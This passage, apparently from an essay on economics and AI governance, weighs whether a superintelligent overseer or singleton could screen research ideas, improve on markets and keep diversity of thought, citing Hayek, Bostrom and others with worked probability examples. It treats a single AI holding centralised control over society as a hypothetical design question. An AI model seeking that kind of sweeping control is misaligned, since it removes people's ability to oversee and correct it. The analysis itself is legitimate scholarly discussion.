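How much this matters depends on how well the overseer can judge ideas before anyone tries them. In the earlier example based on Qian and Xu's model, a committee screens ideas first and is right with probability $a$. The loss from being unable to stop bad research is then $0.5(1-a)$ per idea, which is 0.15 when $a$ is 0.7 but only 0.005 when $a$ is 0.99. A superintelligence with excellent foresight would therefore lose little by being unable to stop bad projects. If Hayek is right that some facts do not exist until somebody acts, its foresight would be worst for the most original ideas, so it would lose most on those.

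Goldstein and Salib argue that even a planner that maximised welfare could not improve on a perfectly functioning market. Economists have proved that, under ideal conditions, such a market cannot be changed to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. A government that dislikes the resulting distribution can change it with lump-sum transfers, payments that do not depend on anything the recipient does. But an overseer that cannot refuse to help losers makes its payments depend on losing, so the argument holds only for an overseer that can already commit to refusing them.

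A single overseer that ran all the experiments itself might also repeat its own blind spots. Suppose that a team has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of the right approach to a problem. Ten teams that think independently have a chance of

$$1-0.8^{10}\approx 89\text{ per cent}$$

that at least one of them will. Ten copies of the same mind that all think alike still have only 20 per cent. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could deliberately increase the diversity within it, for instance by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the ones that do best. The teams would have to differ from one another, and the overseer would have to move resources to whichever succeeded, but the members of the other nine would not have to suffer for having been wrong.
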